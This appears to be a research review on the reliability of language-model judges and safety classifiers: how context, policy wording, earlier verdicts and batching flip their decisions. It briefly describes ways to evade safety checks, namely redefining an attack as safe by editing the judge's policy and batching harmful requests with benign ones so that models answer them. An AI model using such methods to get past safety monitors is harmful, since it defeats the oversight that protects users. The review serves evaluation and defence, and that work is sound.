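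They describe a judgement as two steps. The judge works out what the request is about and how severe it is, and then applies the policy to that reading. An explanation of an unfamiliar word should help with the reading, whereas a new policy should change what follows from it. They measure the response to each with a flip rate. Context-sensitivity is the share of verdicts that change when the experimenter adds information about the request:

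$$\text{context-sensitivity} = \frac{\#\{i : J(x_i, c_i, s) \neq J(x_i, \emptyset, s)\}}{N}$$

Here $J$ is the judge's verdict, $x_i$ is one of $N$ requests, $c_i$ is the added information ($\emptyset$ if there is none) and $s$ is the safety policy. The symbol $\#$ stands for the number of requests whose two verdicts differ. Steerability keeps the request and any added information fixed and changes the policy from $s$ to $s'$:

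$$\text{steerability} = \frac{\#\{i : J(x_i, c_i, s') \neq J(x_i, c_i, s)\}}{N}$$

A high value of either is good only if the right verdicts changed, so Alloula and colleagues also compared the verdicts with human labels.

For the test of context-sensitivity, annotators wrote 194 English requests, 61 of them unsafe, containing slang or events from after July 2024, close to when many of the judges' training data ended. Each request came with a short explanation. In one, a user asks why everyone online is saying "learn Chinese". The explanation is that sports fans say it to underperforming players, implying that they may end up playing in China. No judge changed its verdict on that request, which may be right, since an explanation doesn't have to make a safe request unsafe.

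Relevant explanations raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. F1 combines two things an operator wants: that the judge flags the unsafe requests, and that the requests it flags really are unsafe. The formula is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of unsafe requests the judge flags, $FP$ the number of safe requests it flags and $FN$ the number of unsafe requests it misses. A perfect judge scores 1. The gain varied between models, from 0.09 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS to a slight loss for Alibaba's Qwen3. A second set of 779 requests, in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, came with explanations of regional terms, and there the explanations brought no consistent gain. The likely reason is that most of the judges already knew the terms. Verdicts also changed more often on requests containing words that are rare in large collections of web text.

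The experimenters then shuffled the explanations so that each request came with one written for a different request. F1 did not drop notably in either set, and Alloula and colleagues conclude that judges are "robust to irrelevant context".

That conclusion rests on F1, which can stay the same while individual verdicts change. Suppose a judge flags 40 of the 61 unsafe English requests and 30 of the 133 safe ones, for an F1 of 0.61. Given a shuffled explanation, it could miss eight unsafe requests it had caught, catch eight it had missed, and replace ten of its false alarms with ten new ones. F1 would still be 0.61, but 36 of the 194 verdicts, or 19%, would have flipped.

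Verdicts flipped in both conditions. On the multilingual requests, judges kept their verdicts in over 70% of cases when they received new information, whether or not it was relevant. Flips were about twice as common on the English requests. Some of these flips may be noise, because outputs varied even at temperature zero. The experimenters ran each test five times for this reason, but they don't compare the flips with how often verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated exactly. The results therefore support a claim about average performance, but they don't show that an irrelevant explanation leaves the verdict on a particular request unchanged, which is what matters for a juxtaposition effect.

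### Changes of policy

Judges adapted poorly when the policy's definition of "unsafe" changed. One new definition made all self-harm information safe and all sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive category unsafe, so even a request for resources on self-harm would count as unsafe. On the multilingual requests, judges changed an average of 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed over 15%. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe requests and is 50% for guessing, fell from 67% under the standard definition to 58% and 54% under the new ones. Removing the definition made almost no difference, which suggests that the judges were mostly using a standard they learned in training.

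The judges could follow unusual definitions when these didn't conflict with that training. Most scored above 95% when the policy defined only ball sports as unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2" and removed all mention of safety, judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often in response to the new definitions. Their accuracy usually improved too, but it fell from 68% to 49% when they judged multilingual requests together with the models' responses under the stricter definition.

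A judge that resists a new definition may be working as its developer intended. If it accepted any definition, an attacker who could edit the prompt could define the attack as safe. But when the operator has a legitimate reason for the new policy, such as a newspaper's need to discuss violence, the correct verdict changes, and a judge that keeps its old verdict is wrong.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) found a much stronger response to policy. They gave five judges the same records of agents' behaviour with a strict policy and then a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts flipped, and all but one of the 516 flips were from unsafe to safe, as expected.

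The two results are less contradictory than they look. In Weng and colleagues' main sample, human labels differed between a strict and a lenient standard on half of the items, compared with about 10% in the full benchmark. If the 200 items in this test had the same mix as that sample, about half the verdicts should have flipped. The judge that flipped 71% would then have flipped too many, and the one that flipped 32% too few. Judges probably also follow a more lenient version of a familiar policy more readily than one that makes all self-harm information safe.

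The same study also changed the policy's wording in ways that should not affect the verdict. The experimenters paraphrased the policy or moved its exceptions to the front, and three annotators checked that the meaning was the same. For one judge, moving the exceptions flipped 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate for exact repeats. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and audit times flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. The judge with the 10.5% rate also disagreed with itself on 6.8% of exact repeats, so much of that figure may be noise. When the policy was reworded, the largest model, GPT-5.6-sol, flipped no more verdicts than it did on exact repeats.

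In Weng and colleagues' results, the meaningful change flipped at least 32% of each judge's verdicts, while the meaningless ones flipped about a tenth at most. This doesn't support their conclusion that judges react to both kinds of change with comparable strength and cannot tell them apart. But some judges clearly do respond to both, so an operator who sees one verdict flip after a policy edit can't assume that the new wording justified it.

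### Documents that a judge needs

Some verdicts are impossible to get right without the context. Xu and colleagues' ContextualJudgeBench contains 2,000 pairs of responses to questions about documents or requests to summarise them. The judge sees each pair in both orders and scores a point only if it picks the better response both times, so guessing gives 25%. The best of 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%.

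Two groups of 250 response pairs test the same kind of choice but have opposite correct verdicts. In each pair, one response answers the question and the other says that the document doesn't contain the answer. o1 correctly preferred the answer 96.0% of the time when the document contained it, but correctly preferred the refusal only 48.4% of the time when it didn't. Skywork, a 70-billion-parameter judge, scored 82.4% and 11.2% on the same two groups. Those scores are close to the 100% and 0% that a judge would get if it never read the document and always preferred an answer to a refusal.

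This is good evidence that judges favour answers over refusals, but weaker evidence that they ignore the documents. The two groups use different questions, and a judge could use a document and still misinterpret it. A more direct test would be to delete the passage that contains the answer, keep both responses the same and check whether the judge's preference reverses.

Training can fix much of the problem. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) trained four judges on about 4,000 pairs of responses with their source documents. The judges scored between 70.0% and 75.2% on the same benchmark. Versions trained without the documents scored between 52.3% and 56.9%, little better than guessing, so including the documents in training matters a great deal. Guessing gives 50% because these judges score each response separately, which also means their results aren't directly comparable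 with o1's. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) also reports gains on the benchmark from further training, including better judgements of refusals.

### Errors in both directions

A judge can therefore go wrong by ignoring context as well as by following it. The first error is easy to miss in an experiment that only counts changed verdicts, because a judge that ignored context would never change its verdict and would score perfectly. That judge would also approve copying the images even when the preceding instruction described a theft.

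Choosing the judge whose verdicts change least may make this error more likely. Alloula and colleagues found that the judges that flipped most often after relevant explanations also tended to flip most often after shuffled ones. Some models may be more sensitive to everything in the prompt, which would make it hard for an operator to get the useful sensitivity without the harmful kind. Or some judges may be noisier and flip more often regardless of what the experimenter adds. Running each judge repeatedly on identical prompts would distinguish these possibilities.

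## Earlier items and verdicts: assimilation and contrast

A judge that has just read several excellent essays may mark the next one more generously or more harshly. Assimilation is a shift of the verdict towards the context, and contrast is a shift away from it. If a judge gives an essay 6 out of 10 when reading it alone, a 7 after three excellent essays would be assimilation, and a 5 would be contrast.

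Opposite shifts can cancel in an average. If ten essays each follow the three excellent ones, and five gain a point while five lose one, the average shift is zero although every score changed. The average size of the shifts is 1 point, but random variation of a point in the judge's scores would give the same result. An experimenter therefore needs both averages and a measure of how much scores vary when the context stays the same.

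The comparison also matters, because having any history at all may change a verdict. Let $s_0$ be the average score of a target judged alone, $s_+$ its score after a favourable history and $s_-$ its score after an unfavourable one. Two quantities separate the effects:

$$D = s_+ - s_-, \qquad G = \frac{s_+ + s_-}{2} - s_0$$

$D$ is positive for assimilation and negative for contrast, and $G$ is the general effect of having a history. Suppose an essay scores 6 alone, 7 after strong essays and 7.5 after weak ones. Then $G$ is 1.25 and $D$ is −0.5, which indicates contrast. An experimenter who scored the essay only alone and after strong essays would see a rise from 6 to 7 and report assimilation.

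### Threshold priming

Search engineers first saw this problem in human assessors, who rate how relevant documents are to a query. In 2013 Falk Scholer and colleagues found that assessors who started with documents of low relevance gave later ones higher scores, an effect known as threshold priming. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 2, all of which are now old models.

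Chen and colleagues ran 20 trials for each of ten queries. In each trial, the judge read a batch of passages in one prompt and scored every passage. The batch opened with four or eight passages that human assessors had rated either all 3 or all 0 on a scale from 0 to 3, followed by four or eight passages that the assessors had rated 2.

GPT-4o rated four fixed passages that followed four opening passages. The fixed passages averaged 1.08 after relevant openings and 1.67 after irrelevant ones, a difference of 0.59 points, or about a fifth of the scale. For a query about the life cycle of a flea, the averages were 0.88 and 1.74. The human rating was always 2, so the relevant openings also moved GPT-4o's ratings further from the human rating. With eight opening passages and eight fixed ones, the overall difference grew to 0.77 points.

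Llama 2 70B showed the same contrast in the shortest batches, but not in longer ones. With eight passages in each part, its average score was 0.05 points higher after relevant openings, a barely significant assimilation. Some individual queries shifted much more. Five showed significant assimilation of 0.16 to 0.42 points, two showed contrast of about 0.4 points, and three showed no clear difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that a relevant opening may sometimes act as an anchor that pulls later scores up, but they did not test this.

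The experiment also can't separate the effect of the opening passages from the effect of the judge's own high or low scores for them, because those scores are in its context when it scores the fixed passages.

In a follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce threshold priming by telling the judge to imitate someone with a particular personality, such as high openness to experience. They tested GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models in eight set-ups that differed in batch length and in the relevance of the fixed passages. A low-neuroticism prompt reduced the average shift in six of the eight set-ups for each model. A high-agreeableness prompt reduced it in all eight for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5.

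The personality itself probably did not cause the improvement. For the smaller Llama model, prompts for high and low neuroticism reduced the shift in eight and six set-ups respectively, and prompts for high and low openness reduced it in seven and six. If opposite personalities both help, perhaps any extra instruction would. The study also counts improvements without giving their size, and it measures only the unsigned shift. A prompt that made the judge give every passage the same score would appear to eliminate the shift entirely.

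### The verdict just before

More recent models also show contrast. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accept or reject the same 30 research proposals 200 times, in a new random order each time. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that immediately followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that immediately followed an acceptance.

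Part of this 6.4-point gap is arithmetic. Each batch contains every proposal once, so accepting a good proposal leaves slightly fewer good ones for the remaining places. A judge that always gave each proposal the same verdict, whatever came before it, would still show a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points. Li and Ding deal with this by fitting a model that gives each proposal its own quality. Leaving out a term for the first place in the batch, its simplest form is

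$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta + \beta y + u)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the quality of the proposal, $y$ is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 if it didn't, and $u$ is how lenient the judge is in that batch. A negative $\beta$ means that an acceptance makes the next one less likely. It was negative for all three judges, and for Claude Haiku the verdicts two and three places back had the same kind of effect.

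The fitted models also predicted how often acceptances and rejections would follow one another in 100 new batches, and 34 of the 36 observed rates fell within the predicted ranges. This is good evidence that the contrast is real for these judges and proposals. An operator may well want a judge to compare proposals with the rest of the batch, but the order was random, so the verdict on one proposal is no evidence of the next one's merit.

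### Histories full of "yes" or "no"

Sid-Ali Temkit ran a much larger experiment on earlier verdicts and published the code and data as chutapp's *AMEL*, short for accumulated message effects on LLM judgments. Across 84,088 calls, 12 models judged 63 items on one of three questions: whether code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate or whether a meal was healthy.

Each model judged each item alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier turns in which other items had received verdicts. The verdicts in each history were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or balanced. The supplied verdicts were accurate, so a mostly-"no" history about code contained mostly bad code. Temkit ran every combination ten times at temperature 1.

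The majority verdict changed in 15.3% of cells, where a cell is one item judged by one model after one kind and length of history. Noise probably explains less than half of these changes. In about 88% of the observations, the model had given the same answer every time it judged the item alone, so its majority verdict should rarely change by chance. Even if half of the remaining 12% changed by chance, that would account for only 6 of the 15.3 percentage points.

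Shifts were larger on items where the model's answers were uncertain. In Temkit, the absolute value of Cohen's d (the average shift divided by its standard deviation) was 0.36 for the items on which the model's baseline answers varied most and 0.15 for those on which they never varied. This fits the fact that when two answers are almost equally likely, a small shift in probability can change which is likelier. Temkit also reports a correlation of 0.47 between uncertainty and the absolute size of the shift. This is weaker evidence because ten runs of a judge that answers "yes" half the time will differ from another ten by chance, so uncertain items would show larger absolute shifts even without any history effect.

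Longer histories did not produce larger shifts, and five turns had about the same effect as fifty. In a further test on two models, Temkit put five mostly-"no" turns at the start or end of an otherwise balanced 50-turn history, or spread them throughout it. The shift was about the same each time, and Temkit concluded that five biased turns are enough wherever they occur. But the test did not include a fully balanced 50-turn history for comparison. In the main experiment, balanced histories produced nearly the same average score as mostly-"no" ones (−0.097 and −0.107), so the five biased turns may have added little to the effect of having any history.

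### Which way the verdicts moved

Temkit's headline is that verdicts shift towards the prevailing answer in the history, which would be assimilation. The numbers appear to contradict this. The printed formula for the bias score is

$$BS = P(r^* \mid \text{history}) - P(r^* \mid \text{no history}),$$

where $r^*$ is the prevailing answer. After a mostly-"no" history, $r^*$ is "no", so a negative score means that the model said "no" less often. The average of −0.107 is therefore a rise of about 11 percentage points in "yes" answers. After mostly-"yes" histories the average was +0.049, which is also a rise in "yes" answers. (Both averages come from the version of the study with 11 models.)

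If the formula is right, $G$ is +0.078 and $D$ is −0.058, measured in probability of "yes". Having a history made the judges answer "yes" more often, and slightly more so when the history was mostly "no", which is a general effect plus a small contrast effect. The value of $D$ is rough because, as Temkit notes, the two averages cover somewhat different mixes of items.

Two other results agree with the formula. Temkit measured the probability of "yes" directly for one model, GPT-4.1 Nano, on the code questions. It was 0.13 without a history and rose after both kinds of history. The appendix also lists the five comments whose verdicts moved furthest, including "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" GPT-4.1 Nano called this comment inappropriate in all ten runs without a history and appropriate in all ten after a mostly-"no" history. The comment's bias score is −1.00,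 which the appendix correctly describes as a shift away from the prevailing answer.

Elsewhere Temkit treats negative scores as a pull towards "no" and calls Qwen3 4B contrarian. But Qwen3 4B's average was positive, which by the printed formula makes it one of the few models that moved with the history. The public summary of an earlier release by chutapp describes the result as "assimilation, not contrast", whereas the full paper reports assimilation when the history agrees with the correct answer and contrast when it doesn't. Temkit explains the contrast as the model staying close to the evidence in the item. But the score measures how far the verdict moves from the one given without a history, so a judge whose verdict didn't move would score zero, and these items averaged −0.11.

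The other appendices don't settle the question. One reports that 9.7% of answers without a history could not be read as "yes" or "no", compared with 6.3% after mostly-"no" histories. Under the most extreme assumptions about those answers, the overall effect ranges from −0.025 to −0.32, so it remains negative but its size is uncertain. Another appendix covers a test that reversed the code question to ask whether to reject the code, but it gives only ratios of unsigned shifts.

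It is unclear whether the main analysis used the printed formula throughout, and which answer it counted as prevailing in a balanced history. The token test covers one model that already rarely said "yes", so its "yes" rate had much more room to rise than to fall. The released data record the type of history and the answer for each call, so counting the "no" answers in each condition would settle the direction of the effect. Until someone publishes that count, AMEL is evidence that a history changes verdicts, but not that the change is assimilation.

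### Grading in one continuous chat

Temkit wrote the histories in the main experiment, but a judge that grades many texts in one chat creates its own. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had Grok-4.1-Fast grade 50 graduate students' reports on research papers. The model graded each report separately, then graded them all in one chat, first in alphabetical order of file name and then in reverse. They repeated each arrangement three times and averaged the grades.

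Grades in both chats differed significantly from the separate grades, and the students' relative standing also changed. The researchers measured agreement in standing with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of grades keep every student in the same relative position and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.37 between the separate grades and the alphabetical chat, 0.51 between the separate grades and the reversed chat, and 0.53 between the two chats.

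Grading the reports separately more than once shows how much the grades vary by chance. The lowest correlation between two such runs was 0.67, on the full set of 180 reports. Those were single runs, whereas the figures for the chats use averages of three, which should agree better if the history has no effect. The history therefore probably did affect the grades. The paper does not report whether grades rose or fell, so it can't show assimilation or contrast. It also can't separate the effect of earlier grades from that of a very long prompt.

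Zhou and colleagues also conclude that the chat moved the model away from human graders, but this is based on very few reports. They measured the share of reports with low human grades that were also in the model's bottom 20%. This share was 41.7% for separate grading, 33.3% for the alphabetical chat and 25.0% for the reversed one, which is consistent with five, four and three reports out of 12.

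### Earlier scores for the same response

An earlier verdict can also concern the target itself. Some systems ask a model to revise a response until a judge passes it, and the judge's prompt may include the score from the previous round. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such a score with eight models and 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality. The judge scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, it also stated that the text was a revision. The last condition kept that statement and added an attempt number and a previous score, which the experimenters had drawn at random from below 4.

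Average scores fell in the last condition for all eight models, by between 0.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The drop was statistically significant for seven of them. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. Scores for code reviews changed least, by an average of 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers.

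The fall looks like assimilation towards a low score, but every previous score was below the pass mark, so the judges may instead have become stricter with a text that had failed before. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and it made almost no difference whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9. For one summary, however, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the previous score, which is consistent with assimilation. The attempt number may also have contributed. Testing a previous score above 4 would help to separate these explanations. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports that feedback from a previous judge raised scores in every configuration, so an earlier verdict does not always make a judge stricter.

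The evidence for assimilation is clearer with labels. Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 real messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. A human had given each message one of three labels. For 219 of the messages, they showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label as the previous verdict. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and its agreement with that wrong label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%. An older classifier had mislabeled the other 222. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did.

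Some movement toward the earlier verdict was reasonable if the operator wanted the best estimate from everything available, because a second opinion from a competent judge is evidence, and this judge had no information showing that the scores were random. But if the operator wanted an independent check, any movement made the second verdict less independent and carried errors from the first round into it.

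### Comparison with the face experiments

In the Kuleshov replications that found an effect, viewers' ratings of a neutral face mostly moved towards the emotion of the scene. Model judges' verdicts don't move consistently in one direction.

| Experiment | Earlier material | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Face experiments | A scene the person seems to be looking at | Assimilation, sometimes close to zero |
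| Chen and colleagues | Other passages and the judge's scores for them | Mostly contrast, with slight assimilation for one model in longer batches |
| Li and Ding | The judge's verdict on the previous proposal | Contrast |
| Temkit's AMEL | Supplied verdicts on other items | Unsettled |
| Zhou and colleagues | The judge's earlier reports and grades | Not reported |
| Kapetanovic and colleagues | A low score or wrong label for the target | Assimilation for labels, probably for scores |

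The direction of the effect may depend on what the earlier material is about. A coffin shot seems to give information about the man looking at it, and a previous label gives information about the message being judged, so the judge has reason to move towards both. A separate research proposal gives no information about the next one, but the judge can compare the two, and an average proposal looks worse beside a good one.

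This explanation is only a guess from experiments that differ in their models, tasks and scales. The face experiments with unrelated photographs fit it poorly, because they found weak assimilation or almost no effect where it would predict contrast. A direct test would show one judge the same earlier text twice, once labeled as another person's work and once as an earlier draft of the target.

### Starting each item afresh

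Temkit's main recommendation is to judge every item in a new conversation, and Zhou and colleagues also recommend separate sessions. This removes the earlier items and verdicts from the judge's context, so they can't affect the verdict, and the operator doesn't need to know whether they would have caused assimilation or contrast. If repeating the instructions for every item is too expensive, Temkit suggests using a new conversation at least for items the judge is unsure about.

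Starting a new conversation does not help if the software inserts the old score into the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore recommend leaving such information out. When they instead told GPT-4.1 to disregard it, accuracy on the marketing messages stayed at 74.4% whether or not the judge saw a wrong label. On the one summary they tested, the size of the previous score no longer mattered with this instruction, but the average score still fell by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without it. Asking the judge to reason step by step increased the fall to 0.63.

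The alternatives for operators who must keep items together have less support. Temkit recommends mixing items likely to get a "yes" with items likely to get a "no", but in a small test with three models, mixed batches had an average bias score of −0.116, compared with −0.015 for batches sorted from good items to bad. Lowering the temperature did not clearly help either. Chen and colleagues suggest judging the same documents several times in random orders, which should spread the effect of a strong opening across all the documents. Li and Ding show that random order is enough to find the best item when the items differ sufficiently in quality. To compare two groups of items, they recommend estimating quality with their fitted model, because simple averages can remain biased no matter how many batches the judge reads.

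Judging each item in a fresh conversation works well for essays, proposals and messages from unrelated people, but not for a monitor that has to decide whether a user's latest request is part of a fraud, because the user's earlier messages may contain the evidence. The monitor can still start a new conversation for each user, and it can read those messages without seeing its own earlier verdicts.

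## Other items in the same prompt

Students answering a school science question had to say how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition. The reference answer is that the optimum lies within the range. One student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", and a human grader marked it correct. Xie and Alanwar had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, grade this answer alone and in random batches of 25 answers, each batch in a single prompt. The model graded the answer CORRECT when it was alone, with a probability of 0.97. It graded the same answer PARTIAL in two of the batches, with probabilities of 1.00 and 0.85, and CORRECT in a third, with a probability of 1.00.

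These verdicts were not borderline. In the first batch, the verdict stayed at PARTIAL when the experimenters relabelled the answers or reworded the instruction. The prompt even included a statement that each answer is graded on its own.

### Separability

A judge is separable if it gives an item the same verdict whatever other items share the prompt and wherever the item stands among them. Xie and Alanwar describe an item's place in a batch by its slot $s$, the set $N$ of its neighbours and the order $\omega$ in which those neighbours appear. If $Y_i$ is the verdict on item $i$, separability requires

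$$Y_i(s, N, \omega) = Y_i(s', N', \omega')$$

for every item and any two such contexts.

Anyone who puts unrelated items in one prompt to save money is assuming this, but nothing in a decoder-only model enforces it. The model writes the verdicts from left to right, and the probability of a full set of $k$ verdicts is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=0}^{k-1} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ stands for all the texts in the prompt, $y_t$ for the verdict in slot $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the verdicts before it. Every factor contains every text, and every factor after the first also contains earlier verdicts.

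The verdict on an item should sometimes depend on the other items in the prompt. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, give the example of a search for the ecological role of sea otters in kelp forests. One passage explains that otters keep sea urchin numbers down, and another says that unchecked urchins destroy kelp but doesn't mention otters. A judge can easily miss the relevance of the second passage unless it has also read the first. In contrast, the correctness of a student's answer doesn't depend on which other answers are graded with it.

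### How many decisions change

Xie and Alanwar used 2,000 items for each of three tasks. The judge rated social-media comments on five levels of harm, graded short answers as incorrect, partial or correct, and predicted customers' star ratings from the text of their reviews. A threshold turned each verdict into a decision about whether a comment reached the middle level of harm, an answer was fully correct, or a review gave at least four stars.

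Each judge saw every item alone and in three random partitions, each of which split the 2,000 items into 80 batches of 25. A new partition gave nearly every item new neighbours, a new slot and a new order. To measure how often trivial changes flip a decision (the noise floor), the experimenters kept the batches the same and renamed the item labels, reworded the instruction, or ran the prompts one at a time instead of several together on the same chip. The last change isolates rounding noise, which flipped 0.5% to 2.1% of decisions on harm and grading.

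The table shows the percentage of decisions that flipped between two random partitions, with the largest of the three baselines in brackets.

| Judge | Harm | Grading | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 (4.6) | 12.9 (4.7) | 3.9 (2.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 (6.2) | 11.7 (4.6) | 3.6 (1.7) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0 (4.4) | 10.7 (4.2) | 2.9 (1.4) |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7 (5.9) | 21.7 (8.4) | 3.5 (2.1) |
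| GLM-4-9B | 16.2 (6.5) | 15.6 (8.0) | 2.9 (1.3) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0 (3.8) | 9.1 (2.8) | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6 (5.5) | 10.3 (4.7) | not tested |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4 (2.6) | 5.9 (1.8) | not tested |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1 (3.2) | 10.6 (4.3) | not tested |

On the harm and grading tasks, a new partition flipped 11% to 22% of decisions for the five smaller models and 6% to 15% for the four larger ones. Every model's flip rate on both tasks was roughly two to three and a half times the largest baseline. For star ratings, the flip rate exceeded the baseline by less than 2 points, and the effect failed the test of generality that Xie and Alanwar had set before the experiment.

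The neighbours did affect the star ratings. The predicted rating changed between partitions for 16% to 21% of reviews, but most changes, such as a move from one star to two, did not cross the threshold. The judges also predicted the customers' real ratings very well (AUROC 0.96), so few reviews were near the threshold.

Giving each low-confidence item its own prompt would only partly solve the problem. On harm and grading, 14% to 38% of the decisions that a judge made with low confidence when given the item alone flipped between partitions, but so did 6% to 21% of those it made with high confidence. Smaller batches don't solve the problem either. With five items in a prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from the judge's decisions on single items, compared with 12% to 23% for batches of fifty.

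All nine models have open weights and at most 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the strongest closed models would do. Greater size alone doesn't seem to prevent these flips, since Qwen3-32B flipped about as many harm decisions as Qwen3-8B. Xie and Alanwar also report earlier work with a closed model that moderates Chinese video comments. Judging 16 comments per request instead of one changed 9.2% and 10.7% of its decisions on two test sets, compared with 1.7% and 1.5% when it judged the same batches again. They did not release the data.

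In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had two models decide which papers belong in five literature reviews. Moving from one paper per prompt to batches of 20 flipped 5.6% to 26.7% of decisions for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.3% to 14.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They did not repeat identical prompts to measure how often decisions change by chance. The closest baseline is a test that added a sentence giving the true share of relevant papers, which flipped at most 2.3% of Llama's single-paper decisions and 6.3% of GPT-5-mini's. The evidence that batching changes decisions is therefore strong for Llama and weaker for GPT-5-mini.

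In that experiment, batching made Llama include more papers in the four reviews where 3% to 17% were relevant. In the one review where 53% were relevant, it lowered the share that Llama included by 25 percentage points. Batching may have pushed Llama toward a moderate number of inclusions per batch, whatever the batch contained, but a single balanced review is weak evidence for that.

Batching affects how models answer requests as well as how they judge responses. *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often answer harmful requests batched with benign ones, even though they would refuse the same requests alone. It also reports that reward models' preference for the safe reply shrinks as the batch grows.

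### Order, slot and membership

A new partition changes the batch's membership, each item's slot and the order of the items all at once. To separate these changes, Xie and Alanwar built further batches that made only some of them. One version shuffled all 25 items within the same batch, which changes the slot and the order but not the membership. Another kept each item in its slot and gave it new neighbours. A third kept certain items in place and shuffled the rest around them, which changes only the order.

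In Qwen3-8B's harm ratings, for example, an average of 14.9% of decisions flipped between partitions, and 12.8% flipped when the same comments appeared in a new order. The difference of 2.1 points, or 14% of the flips, is the effect of membership. When each comment kept its slot but got new neighbours, 13.0% flipped, so the slot accounts for 1.9 points, or about an eighth of the flips. Order accounts for most of the rest.

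Across the five smaller models, order accounted for 62% to 80% of the flips on harm and grading, the slot for 5% to 17%, and membership for 0% to 14%. The rest came from combinations of slot and membership. The experimenters' preset measure of membership gave higher figures, but they concluded that it put too much weight on the first slot, where decisions change least. In a later run, the judges graded every batch in nine different orders, which measures the effect of membership more precisely. That effect was clearly above zero for every model on both tasks.

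The neighbours still matter, because order has an effect only when they differ. Shuffling 24 identical neighbours would change nothing. In this split, "membership" means only the effect that remains after averaging over every possible arrangement of the same batch.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a model trained to pick out relevant passages. For each query, they tested one relevant passage 30 times, each time in a batch of ten passages, and measured how much the verdict varied. The variance was 0.062 when the prompt stayed exactly the same, 0.103 when they shuffled the passages and 0.113 when they also replaced the other nine. Random sampling therefore accounted for about 55% of the total variance, position and order for 36%, and the choice of neighbours for 9%. They treat these shares as approximate because the sources of variance aren't fully independent. Average accuracy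 was between 0.27 and 0.28 in all three conditions.

### The square-root law

Xie and Alanwar explain the high flip rates with a threshold model. In this model, the judge gives each item a hidden score and outputs yes if the score is above a threshold. The score differs between items and changes slightly when the same item appears in another context. Let $D$ be the share of the total variance that comes from the context. If the scores are normally distributed, an item's scores in two random contexts have a correlation of $\rho = 1 - D$.

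When the threshold is at the average score, the flip rate follows from simple geometry. Measure the scores from the threshold, in standard deviations, and write them as

$$z = u, \qquad z' = \rho u + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,w,$$

where $u$ and $w$ are independent standard normal variables. The pair $(u, w)$ is a point in a plane, and it is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The first score is positive on one side of a line through the centre, and the second is positive on one side of another such line. The angle between the lines is $\arccos\rho$. The two decisions differ only if the point falls in one of the two opposite wedges between the lines, which together cover $2\arccos\rho$ of the full $2\pi$. This gives

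$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi},$$

where the approximation holds for small $D$.

If the context contributes 1% of the variance, it flips 4.5% of decisions. If it contributes 10%, it flips 14.4%. Ten times the variance produces only about three times the flips, so even a tiny variance flips a noticeable number of decisions. This is because the typical shift in a score is proportional to $\sqrt{D}$, and so is the number of items close enough to the threshold for that shift to move them across it. If the threshold is $h$ standard deviations from the average, the flip rate is multiplied by about $e^{-h^2/2}$. At one standard deviation, a context that contributes 1% of the variance flips about 2.7% of decisions.

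For the five smaller models, Xie and Alanwar put $D$ between 0.06 and 0.24 on harm and grading and below 0.01 on star ratings. They calculated these values from the flips, so the match with the flip rates doesn't test their statistical model. A better test is the share of items that get mixed decisions across six batches, which the model was not fitted to. That share ranged from 24.5% to 49.9%, and the model predicted it with an average error of 0.4 percentage points. With fifteen batches, its prediction was 1.8 points too low. The assumption that context adds the same normally distributed variation to every item is therefore probably wrong in detail, with some items more sensitive than others. The flip rates in the table don't depend on this assumption.

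### Why accuracy and AUROC barely change

For the five smaller models, judging items in batches instead of alone changed AUROC on harm and grading by between −0.033 and +0.010. An operator who validated these judges on labelled examples would therefore probably have approved batching.

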